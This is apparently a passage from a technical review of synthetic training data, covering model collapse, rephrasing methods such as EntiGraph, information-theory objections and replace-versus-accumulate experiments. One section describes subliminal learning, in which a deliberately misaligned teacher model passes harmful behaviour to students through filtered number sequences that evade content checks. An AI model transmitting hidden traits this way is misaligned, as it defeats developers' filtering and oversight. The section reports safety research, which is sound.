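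Other mathematical results for this case are similar. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that a simple statistical model of next-word prediction always collapses when trained only on synthetic data. In a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that fitted Gaussians collapse unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data is kept.

### The language-model experiment in Nature

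Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, using wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on this text before further training and 34 after training on the real articles.

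They then split the original training set into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it. They repeated the cycle, publishing sample outputs up to generation 9, and ran each version of the experiment five times.

In one version, each model trained for five passes over the data, and the training data included no original text after the first generation. Shumailov and colleagues describe the result as "losing some performance, from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Since the model trained on real text scored 34, they probably mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. That is much worse than 34 but much better than 115, so the later models did learn something about the task from generated text. In the other version, each model trained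 for ten passes, and every generation's data included a random 10% of the original. Performance degraded only slightly.

The decline is easier to see in the sample outputs than in the scores. The generation 0 model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled but relevant paragraph about churches. Given the same passage, the generation 5 model listed languages, and the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases to check whether repetition was the cause, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

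They also used the first model, trained on real text, to measure how probable the later models' output was. The later models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as the theory predicts. But they also produced a growing tail of text that the first model would never have generated. Collapse in a language model therefore introduces mistakes as well as removing variety.

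It is uncertain how well these results apply to larger systems. Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily repeat the experiment with bigger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the cost. They also generated text with a beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step. This favours common phrasing, so it probably sped up the loss of rare material. But every prompt came from a real article, so even the version with no original training data had some real text to guide it. A loop without such prompts might decline faster.

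### Image generators

According to *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), Martínez and colleagues were the first to study a similar decline in diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. They found that the variety of the images collapsed.

*Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) describes how Alemohammad and colleagues compared three training loops. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on generated images. In the synthetic augmentation loop, it trains on generated images and the original real ones. In the fresh data loop, each model also receives new real images. Only the fresh data loop avoided degradation, which the researchers called "MADness" by analogy with mad cow disease.

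The synthetic augmentation loop never discards the original data, so its result suggests that keeping a fixed set of real images isn't always enough to prevent degradation. Other researchers have found that such a loop need not collapse if the synthetic share is low enough.

Part of the decline also comes from how people use image generators. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *A Tale of Tails* that Alemohammad and colleagues built a sampling bias into their training loops that made the data less varied with each generation. Real image tools have settings with the same effect, because users tend to prefer typical, clean-looking pictures to unusual ones.

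*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between mitigating the decline in quality and preventing it. With mitigation, quality stops falling but levels off no higher than that of the first generation. Fresh real data or a verifier can prevent the decline because both bring in outside information. The paper claims that its training method, SIMS, is the first to prevent the decline without outside information.

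### Diminishing returns from synthetic data

Synthetic data can hurt a model's performance even if the model never produces nonsense, because the data may stop being useful. Dohmatob and colleagues studied this using scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its training data grows.

Natural data contains many rare items. In a typical corpus, the frequency of the $i$-th most common item is roughly proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is greater than 1. Dohmatob and colleagues imagine a learner that only memorises, so it answers correctly about exactly the items it has seen. After $T$ real examples, its error is proportional to $T^{-(1-1/\beta)}$. With $\beta = 1.5$, this is $T^{-1/3}$, so eight times as much data halves the error. More data keeps helping because there are always rare items the learner hasn't seen.

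Generated data runs out of rare items. Finite samples miss some of them, and developers' settings remove others. In top-p sampling, for example, a program considers only the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the probability. Lowering the temperature, another common setting, moves probability from rare tokens to common ones. If the synthetic data contains only the $k$ most common items, the error becomes

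$$E \approx T^{-(1-1/\beta)} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

More data reduces the first term but not the second. With $\beta = 1.5$ and $k = 1{,}000$, and ignoring constant factors, the error can't fall below about 0.03, and improvement slows after about 32,000 examples.

In one special case of the formula, finite sampling is the only thing that removes items. If the generator learned from $T_0$ real examples, the learner's minimum error is then about what it would have reached by training directly on those examples, however much text the generator produces. After $n$ generations, this minimum is $n$ times as high.

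Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. They gave the model the first 96 tokens of each passage, had it write the last 32, and trained the next model on those 32. The first generated dataset was still useful, but less useful than real text, and the second was much less useful. Mixing in a random 2% of the original data made the decline much milder.

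In another test, they trained small models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model trained on correct examples learned new divisors in bursts as it saw more data, but a model trained only on another model's answers never learned some of them. Large common divisors are rare among random pairs of numbers, so this is a clear case of a model failing to learn a skill because rare examples were missing from its training data.

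Synthetic data can still be useful under this theory. Dohmatob and colleagues show that when real data is scarce, adding generated data lowers the error until it reaches the floor.

### "Strong model collapse"

The later paper *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes the more alarming claim that even if only 1% of a training set is synthetic, making the set larger can eventually stop improving the model. By the same formula, 0.1% would be enough. The claim is correct under the paper's assumptions but depends heavily on them.

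The setting is linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in many dimensions. Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x$, but 10% of the training examples come from a model that has learned $y = 3x$. With enough data, the fitted line will have a slope of 2.1. More data in the same proportions only makes that wrong answer more precise. In general, the error on real data is approximately

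$$E \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, $d$ is the number of input features, $n$ is the number of examples, $p$ is the synthetic share, and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the real and synthetic labels. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second stays the same.

The second term can be tiny, however, so although improvement eventually stops, the remaining error may be too small to notice. If one item in a thousand is synthetic, the second term is a millionth of $c^2$. If the label noise $\sigma^2$ is as large as $c^2$, the two terms are then equal only when there are a million examples for every input feature. At a synthetic share of 1%, they are equal at 10,000 examples per feature.

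The result also requires the synthetic share to stay fixed as the dataset grows, and the synthetic labels to be wrong in a consistent direction. Random errors would average out. Dohmatob and colleagues considered whether a developer who can tell real data from synthetic data could avoid the problem by weighting them differently. With plenty of data, the best weight for the synthetic part approaches zero, which amounts to discarding it.

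They define synthetic data unusually broadly, as any training data whose distribution differs from the real one. Consistent mistakes by human annotators would therefore limit the learner just as a model's would, and a model's answers would cause no problem if they were all correct. This means a verifier that removes wrong answers could help.

Dohmatob and colleagues also ran experiments outside this setting. With small networks that read handwritten digits, progress slowed and levelled off as the synthetic share increased. With GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, trained on simple children's stories, synthetic data slowed progress, and the researchers expected a plateau but did not observe one. When they trained three versions of GPT-2 entirely on synthetic stories, the larger ones did better with less than about 10 billion training tokens, and the smaller ones with more than about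 30 billion.

Some summaries leave out the conditions. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that recovery is then nearly impossible. The first claim depends on the assumptions above. The second is reasonable for a closed loop, where there is no other source for the lost information, but a developer who still has the original data can train a new model on it.

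### Which parts of language weaken

Theories based on sampling predict that rare features of language disappear first. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tested this prediction and found that rarity explains less than expected. Liu ran eleven generations of self-training on each of five models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. In each generation, each model generated 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained on them, with no human text.

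Liu tracked 17 features and sorted them in advance by structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations each requires. A writer can add "however" to almost any sentence, so its depth is 0. A passive such as "the cup was broken" needs an extra verb and a rearranged sentence, so its depth is 2. The table shows how the frequency of some of these features changed in GPT-2, along with the average change for all features at each depth.

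| Depth | Examples | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "However" and similar words +126%, hedges such as "perhaps" +44%, em-dashes +29%, exclamation marks −99% | +25% |
| 1 | Regular past tense +80%, colons −65% | −10% |
| 2 | Question marks −92%, parentheses −57%, passives −56% | −47% |
| 3 | Subjunctives −53% | −53% |

Common measures of complexity rose over the same period. Grammatical trees were deeper (up 45%), words were longer, and vocabulary within each passage was more varied. According to Liu, the trees grew because the model strung phrases together, while structures such as questions and passives were disappearing. The settings discouraged the model from repeating words, which may explain part of the increase in variety. On their own, these measures would make the writing seem richer.

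Across all five models, a feature's depth predicted how fast it declined better than its original frequency did, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23 respectively. Liu also trained GPT-2 on fresh human text for the same number of generations, and the relationship with depth disappeared. This control is the strongest part of the study because it shows that the pattern comes from self-training, not continued training in general.

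The evidence that depth is the explanation is weaker. The relationship was not statistically significant in GPT-2 alone ($p = 0.14$), and depth accounts for only about 29% of the variation in rank. Individual features also changed differently across models. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became 44% more frequent and parentheses more than eight times as frequent. Liu attributes the loss of exclamation marks, a depth 0 feature, to their low starting rate of 1.03 per thousand tokens, but hedges started at 1.16 and became more frequent. All the prompts were statements, which may have discouraged questions from the start. The study does show that self-training changes language unevenly and that summary measures can miss the damage, but larger models may lose different features.

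### Which experiments discard the original data

How much models degrade depends heavily on whether the original data stays in the training set. Researchers call the regime "replace" if each generation's synthetic data displaces all earlier data, and "accumulate" if it is added to the earlier data.

| Experiment | Original data in later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, main version | Discarded, except as prompts | Clear decline |
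| Shumailov and colleagues, second version | Random 10% included each time | Slight decline |
| Alemohammad and colleagues, fully synthetic loop | Discarded | Decline |
| Alemohammad and colleagues, augmentation loop | Kept | Decline |
| Alemohammad and colleagues, fresh data loop | New real images each time | No decline |
| Dohmatob and colleagues, Llama 2 | Discarded, except as prompts | Data less useful each generation |
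| Dohmatob and colleagues, Llama 2 with mixing | Random 2% included | Much milder decline |
| Dohmatob and colleagues, regression | Kept at a fixed share, one round only | Improvement stops |
| Liu | Discarded | Uneven loss of structures |

Critics object that no developer discards everything people have written and trains only on a model's output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that later researchers proposed a simple remedy of keeping some of the human data and adding generated data to it. Developers can also still use web archives from before 2023.

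This objection is persuasive for knowledge that those archives contain, but less so for anything newer. An archive from 2022 has nothing about later events, discoveries or slang, so developers have to get that material from recent text, much of which models wrote. For these newer subjects, there may be no large body of human writing to go back to, and the "replace" experiments may be a better guide.

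Shumailov and colleagues therefore see a "first mover advantage" for companies that collected web text before language models became common. They suggest that companies share information about which text their models produced, so that others can filter it out. Otherwise, they warn, training new models may become harder for anyone without early web archives or a large supply of human writing.

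## The view that synthetic data works as a reworking of human data

Developers usually keep the human documents in their training sets and add rewritten versions. They think synthetic data is useful when it restates, combines or explains real material. It can help without adding new facts, because models often fail to learn a fact that appears only once or twice in their training text.

Some developers now rework human data on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Arcee's language models. About 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web pages, 1 trillion from similar work in other languages, and 800 billion from rewriting and improving selected code files. The largest model was trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into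 that mix, it would make up about 40% of it.

Developers also use synthetic data to make up for a shortage of text in one language. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean-focused model, lists 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens in a corpus of 19.7 trillion, and the synthetic share reaches 64% in the later phases of training. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes its synthetic data as "primarily grounded in organic (human-generated) content". *K2-V2* (2025) advises developers that synthetic data is effective when they derive it from existing documents. Its corpus includes roughly 950 billion words of questions and answers that a small model wrote from such documents.

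These reports show what developers chose to do, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. They also do not explain why a second version of a document would teach a model anything the first did not.

### Three ways to rework a text

The simplest method is to have a model rephrase web pages. In one common style, the model rewrites the page in clear, well-organised English like Wikipedia's. In another, it turns the page into a question-and-answer conversation. A rambling forum post about a leaking tap might become a short guide in the first style, and a series of questions and answers about washers and valves in the second. The developer then lightly filters the results and mixes them with ordinary web text.

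Textbook-style generation relies much less on a source. A program picks a few keywords from a large collection of web pages and asks a model to write a chapter or tutorial on that topic, with definitions, worked examples and exercises. The hope is that models will learn more efficiently from dense teaching material than from ordinary web text. Microsoft's Phi models made the method well known. Because the keywords supply only the topic, both the facts and the mistakes come from the generating model's memory.

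Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, developed a third method, EntiGraph, for teaching an existing model the contents of a small collection of documents. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. The program forms every pair and every group of three from the list. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.
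3. For each pair or group, the language model receives the document again and writes an analysis of how those entities are related in it.
4. The developer continues a model's pre-training on all these analyses, mixed with some general text.

Giving the generator the document at each step makes it less likely to invent facts. The list of combinations makes it write about something different each time, whereas a model asked to paraphrase one page a hundred times soon starts to repeat itself.

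### What EntiGraph achieved

Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph on 265 articles and short books totaling about 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4 Turbo to turn these into 455 million tokens of analysis, 350 times as much text. They then trained Llama 3 8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, on this analysis and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

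The table compares models that answered from memory with models that could consult the documents. "Retrieval" means a search program found relevant passages and added them to the question.

| Model | Access to the documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.49% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.30% |
| Llama 3 8B trained with EntiGraph | None | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieval | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B trained with EntiGraph | Retrieval | 62.60% |
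| GPT-4 | The whole document | 86.09% |

Training with EntiGraph raised Llama's accuracy by 16.7 points, about 80% of what it gained from looking things up. Training on the original documents made it worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a small, narrow collection damaged the model's general English and presented each fact in too few ways. Ordinary paraphrasing helped less than EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens, about 29 times the length of the originals, because accuracy was rising too slowly.

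Most of the improvement probably came from the documents rather than from what GPT-4 already knew about these books. GPT-4 got only 51.3% without the documents, and the much smaller student scored higher.

Yang and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Suppose one passage links Alice to a company and another links the company to a lawsuit. A learner that only memorises will store both links but not the one between Alice and the lawsuit. EntiGraph prompts the generator about that pair directly, so the generator derives the connection and includes it in the synthetic text. They write that the method "rearranges" knowledge instead of creating it.

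They represent the documents as a network of $V$ entities in which each possible link appears with probability $\lambda/V$. EntiGraph can add a link from one entity to another only if a chain of existing links already connects them. For large networks and $\lambda > 1$, the share of all possible links that the learner eventually knows approaches

$$C_\lambda = (1-\rho)^2, \qquad \text{where } \rho = e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$$

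and $\rho$ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. With 1,000 entities and $\lambda = 2$, the documents state only 0.2% of the possible links, but the learner ends up with about 63%. The remaining 37% never appear, however much text the generator writes, because nothing in the documents connects those entities. In the experiment, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the quantity of synthetic text doubled, but the model predicts that this growth will eventually level off.

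### The objection from information theory

A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule out gains of this kind. It uses mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$. Let $X$ be whatever the developer wants the model to learn about, $D$ the available documents, and $Z$ the trained model. If the training process has no source of information about $X$ other than $D$, then

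$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

Processing the documents can't make them more informative about the world. If a witness statement leaves out the colour of a car, no summary, translation or analysis of the statement will reveal it.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to a model that trains on its own output. If the model $Z_t$ writes the data on which the next model, $Z_{t+1}$, trains, and nothing else enters the loop, then

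$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

Each generation of models contains at most as much information about the world as the last. In practice, it contains less because of sampling and training errors, so the theorem would lead one to expect model collapse. Random sampling doesn't help, because it adds variety without adding information about the world.

The limit changes if some outside signal $S$ affects the training. It then becomes

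$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

The last term is the information about the world that $S$ carries and the current model lacks. Li and colleagues have in mind signals such as a program that tests code, fixed grading criteria, or a teacher model that doesn't change along with the student. They stress that the signal must stay independent of the student, because if it drifts as the student changes, training becomes a closed loop again.

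A human document can also serve as the outside signal if the model hasn't fully learned it, which answers part of the objection. The theorem sets an upper limit on what a model can learn from its data, and real models can be far below that limit. The 265 documents contained the answers to Yang and colleagues' questions, yet the model did worse after training on them directly, so it still had plenty to learn from them without any new facts.

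But the theorem would apply equally to a model that read the original documents again, so it doesn't explain why a model should learn more from a rewritten version than from the original. Explaining that requires considering the model's limits as a learner.

### Why the form of the data matters

The data-processing inequality does not account for the work of computation. The number 8,633 completely determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so writing them next to it adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it saves the reader the work of finding them. For a number hundreds of digits long, that could be more work than any computer could do.

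Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build a theory of information around this point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They note that AlphaZero's rules and learning method fit in a short program, so on the classical account its trained network contains almost no information beyond that program. Yet the network plays chess better than any person. They argue that the classical account goes wrong by assuming an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out perfect play from the rules alone.

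Their alternative measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Suppose the observer wants to store the data $X$ in as few bits as possible. It can use a program $P$ that predicts the data, and then store whatever the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, let

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\left\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

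where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity is the length of the best program, $S_T(X) = |P^{*}|$. The second term, evaluated for that program, measures what still looks random to the observer. A long string of alternating zeros and ones scores low on both, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity but a great deal of randomness. English prose has high epiplexity, because predicting it well requires a long program that captures grammar, facts and habits of thought.

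Researchers can't search through every program, so they estimate epiplexity from a neural network's training. A rough estimate is the area between the network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls a long way over a long time, the network has learned a lot of structure.

In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues showed that computation alone can produce such structure. They used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is either on or off and updates by a fixed rule based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A language model received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates, which the first row completely determined. Under rule 15 the model quickly learned a simple repeating pattern, and under rule 30 it learned nothing. Under rule 54 it kept improving with more computation, so that rule produced the most epiplexity.

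Another experiment is closer to rewriting, because it presented the same facts in two orders. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games. One version of each record listed the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first. The second order was harder to predict, since the model had to work out how the game could have led to that position, but it produced higher epiplexity. Models trained on the second order did as well on chess puzzles as those trained on the first, and significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

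This is a good reply to the claim that reworked data can't help in principle, but it gives less support to any particular method of rewriting. The experiments on transforming data used cellular automata and chess games, not paraphrased web pages. The models also learned more from the harder version of the chess data, so making text simpler may not always help. Finzi and colleagues emphasise that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task.

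*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tests the idea on a fixed set of 200 million tokens of real web text. The best 300-million-parameter model trained on this text alone, with carefully tuned repetition, reached a loss of 3.55, or a perplexity of about 35. Adding synthetic versions of the same documents lowered the loss on real web text, and more versions lowered it further. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", or inserting explanations into the original, improved the results again. But the model that did the rewriting had also been trained on other text, so some of the gain may come from what it learned there.

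### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled study of these methods, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The real data was unfiltered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model generated the synthetic text. They judged each model by its loss on a varied collection of unseen English text.

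The table shows how models with one billion parameters compared with a model trained only on web text.

| Synthetic text | Alone | Two-thirds synthetic | One-third synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased as clear prose | No clear gain | Better | Better |
| Rephrased as questions and answers | No clear gain | Better | Better |
| Textbook-style | Notably worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

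Mixing rephrased text with web text therefore worked better than replacing the web text entirely. With large amounts of training data, a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Kang and colleagues then trained about 400 more models to find the best proportion of synthetic text. For text rephrased as clear prose, it was consistently about 30%. For text rephrased as questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbook-style text, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the proportions for rephrased text. A high proportion of synthetic text also hurt larger models more than smaller ones.

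It isn't obvious why 30% works so well. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than web text. Web text also matched the word frequencies of the test material more closely, but it didn't produce the best models. They conclude that some trade-off between quality and variety is involved, but they don't identify it precisely.

They also varied the model that did the rewriting. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but the 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion one, and its clear prose was consistently worse. If students mainly benefited from the generator's knowledge, the largest generator should have helped most. The result fits the view that rewriting works by improving the form of the text, although each student in this test trained on only 5 billion tokens.

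Kang and colleagues present their findings as evidence against the claim in "Strong Model Collapse" that even a tiny share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving. Their fitted curves predict that, with unlimited data and model size, most mixtures of synthetic data and web text would reach a lower loss than web text alone. This doesn't refute the theorem, which compares synthetic data with real data from exactly the distribution the model will face. Unfiltered web text differs from the test material too, and the study shows that developers don't have the perfect real data that the theorem takes as its standard.

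Using unfiltered web text also makes the gains look larger than many developers should expect. Rewriting a messy page as clear prose removes advertisements and broken sentences, and an ordinary quality filter might provide some of the same benefit. Kang and colleagues describe this style of rephrasing as similar to aggressive filtering. They measured only loss, and because they studied a single round of training, their results don't show what happens when later models learn from earlier models' rewrites, or how much real data must remain over several rounds.

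Niklaus and colleagues scored models on tests of factual knowledge, reading comprehension and reasoning rather than relying on loss. They trained a model from scratch on 21 billion tokens for each combination of instruction, generator and source text. They then used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion rephrased tokens.

Kang and colleagues' poor results for textbook-style text apply to chapters that a model wrote from a few keywords. They didn't test chapters that a model wrote from a source document. Most of SYNTH, the corpus in *It's All Training*, comes from source passages, so their results are weak evidence on whether a fully synthetic corpus of that kind would fail.

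### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Any model that rewrites or generates text can also pass on its own habits to models trained on that text. Developers can check the text for false statements and offensive language, but Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can pass through data that appears unrelated to it.

Researchers gave one copy of a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as to love owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers and kept only the numbers. They trained a second copy, the student, on those sequences without showing it the instruction. The student became more likely to choose owls when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of such a sequence, and describes students of a cat-loving teacher giving answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of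 course!"

More worrying traits can spread in the same way. Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない*, a Japanese summary of the published study, describes a teacher that the researchers had deliberately made misaligned, so that it behaved harmfully. They removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but students trained on the rest still produced harmful answers. Filtering synthetic data for harmful content therefore doesn't guarantee that the data is safe.

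Cloud and colleagues write in their forum post that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia, the paper describes the mechanism as unclear and acknowledges that traits such as a favourite animal are very simple.

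A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point would matter. Let both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and suppose the teacher's instruction has the same effect as a small change $\Delta$ to its parameters. On some input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small parameter changes. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

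$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta\, J^{\top} J\,\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative for any input. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers pulls its parameters towards the teacher's in general, including those behind the preference for owls. The same calculation doesn't guarantee this for a student with a different starting point, because its $J$ is different.

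Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because the student has to already connect the same biases to the same small shifts in output. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting parameters, training text, size and architecture, and found that teacher and student didn't need to share any of these. It also disputes the explanation in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Since the first claim rested partly on failed attempts to transfer traits between different models, a successful transfer is stronger evidence. A shared base model probably makes the effect stronger or easier to find, but developers shouldn't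 rely on different base models as a complete safeguard.

The risk for rewritten web text is harder to judge. Number sequences carry almost no meaning, but a rewritten page has to follow its source, so the generator has less freedom. The signal also seems fragile, since "Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation" notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys it. Paraphrasing a teacher's output with an unrelated model might therefore be a useful precaution, although that model could introduce its own traits.

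Testing the student only for a known trait can miss other changes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often shift towards related traits as well. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour is emerald may make the student more likely to name a different colour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that most experiments can't show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or only a tendency to mention what the teacher prefers. A developer would need to test for a range of related behaviours, including some that the teacher never showed.

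## How much real data is needed to prevent degradation

Most experiments that produced model collapse discarded the original data after the first generation, which developers have little reason to do. The harm developers should expect depends on how much real data they keep in the training set and how much new real data they continue to add.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the replace and accumulate regimes in linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The first model learns weights $\hat w_1$ from $T$ real examples, each with $d$ input features and a label that contains random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each model then generates new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance. The next model trains on only the newest batch of labels under replacement,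 or on every batch so far, including the real one, under accumulation.

Let $e_n$ be the error that the noise in batch $n$ would cause in a model trained on that batch alone. Under replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's error and adds its own, so $\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n$. Under accumulation, the older $n-1$ batches still average out to $\hat w_{n-1}$, and only the newest batch pulls the model away from it:

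$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + (\hat w_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

The noise in the tenth batch therefore moves the model only a tenth as far. Test error is a squared distance, so that batch adds only a hundredth as much to it. If $E_1 = \sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$ is the first model's error, then

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1$$

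Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone might explain the difference. To separate this effect from that of keeping earlier data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third regime, in which generation $n$ trains on $n$ batches, all generated by the latest model. The error is $E_1(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$, which grows slowly but has no upper limit.

| Error relative to the first model | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
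|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 100 |
| Growing dataset, all from the latest model | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Under accumulation, real data makes up 10% of the training set after ten generations and 1% after a hundred. The error stays bounded even though the real share shrinks towards zero, so this guarantee does not require a fixed minimum share of real data.

### Accumulation in language and image models

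Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models with 9 million to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. In each generation, they sampled a new dataset of the same size from the latest model and trained a new model from scratch. Over five generations, the loss on the original kind of story rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. By the eighth generation of replacement, one model produced phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant".

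As the theory also predicted for its third regime, models trained on growing but fully synthetic datasets still got worse, but more slowly. When new data replaced old data, sampling at a low temperature, which favours common words, sped up the decline.

Accumulation worked less well for images. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. Under replacement, it eventually produced only a single face. Under accumulation, its error still rose slowly. The images continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but the model seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. The collapse theory predicts this loss of tails, which a small rise in average error could easily hide.

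Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, went back to the settings in which Shumailov and colleagues had demonstrated collapse and let the data accumulate instead. For a bell curve fitted to 100 new samples per generation, they proved that the average variance settles at

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{100})}{\pi/\sqrt{100}} \approx 98.4\%$$

of its original value, whereas under replacement it shrinks to zero in almost every chain. The fitted mean's squared error settles at about 1.64% of the original variance. It starts at 1%, so the factor of $\pi^2/6$ turns up again. The researchers also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instruction-following. Over ten generations, the models collapsed under replacement but not under accumulation.

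### A fixed training budget

Under accumulation, each model trains on everything its predecessors saw, plus new data. The web may grow faster than developers' budgets, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested a middle case, in which all data stays in a growing pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Once the pool holds 100 equal batches, only 1% of it is real, so a sample of 1,000 items would contain about ten real ones.

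In all five settings they tried, including small language models, the error on real data fell between those of the other two regimes and usually levelled off at a higher value than under full accumulation. The regression example suggests why. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last, so the pool stabilizes, but every model adds noise from its own limited sample. Nobody had proved the general case by 2025, when a position paper by some of the same researchers reviewed it.

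Kazdan and colleagues also asked whether the number of real examples or their share of the training set matters more. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on many mixtures of real examples and answers from another Gemma model. The number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in loss, and their share explained 34%. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly a thousand synthetic ones helped. With more than that, adding synthetic examples almost always hurt, and removing them sometimes helped more than doubling the real data.

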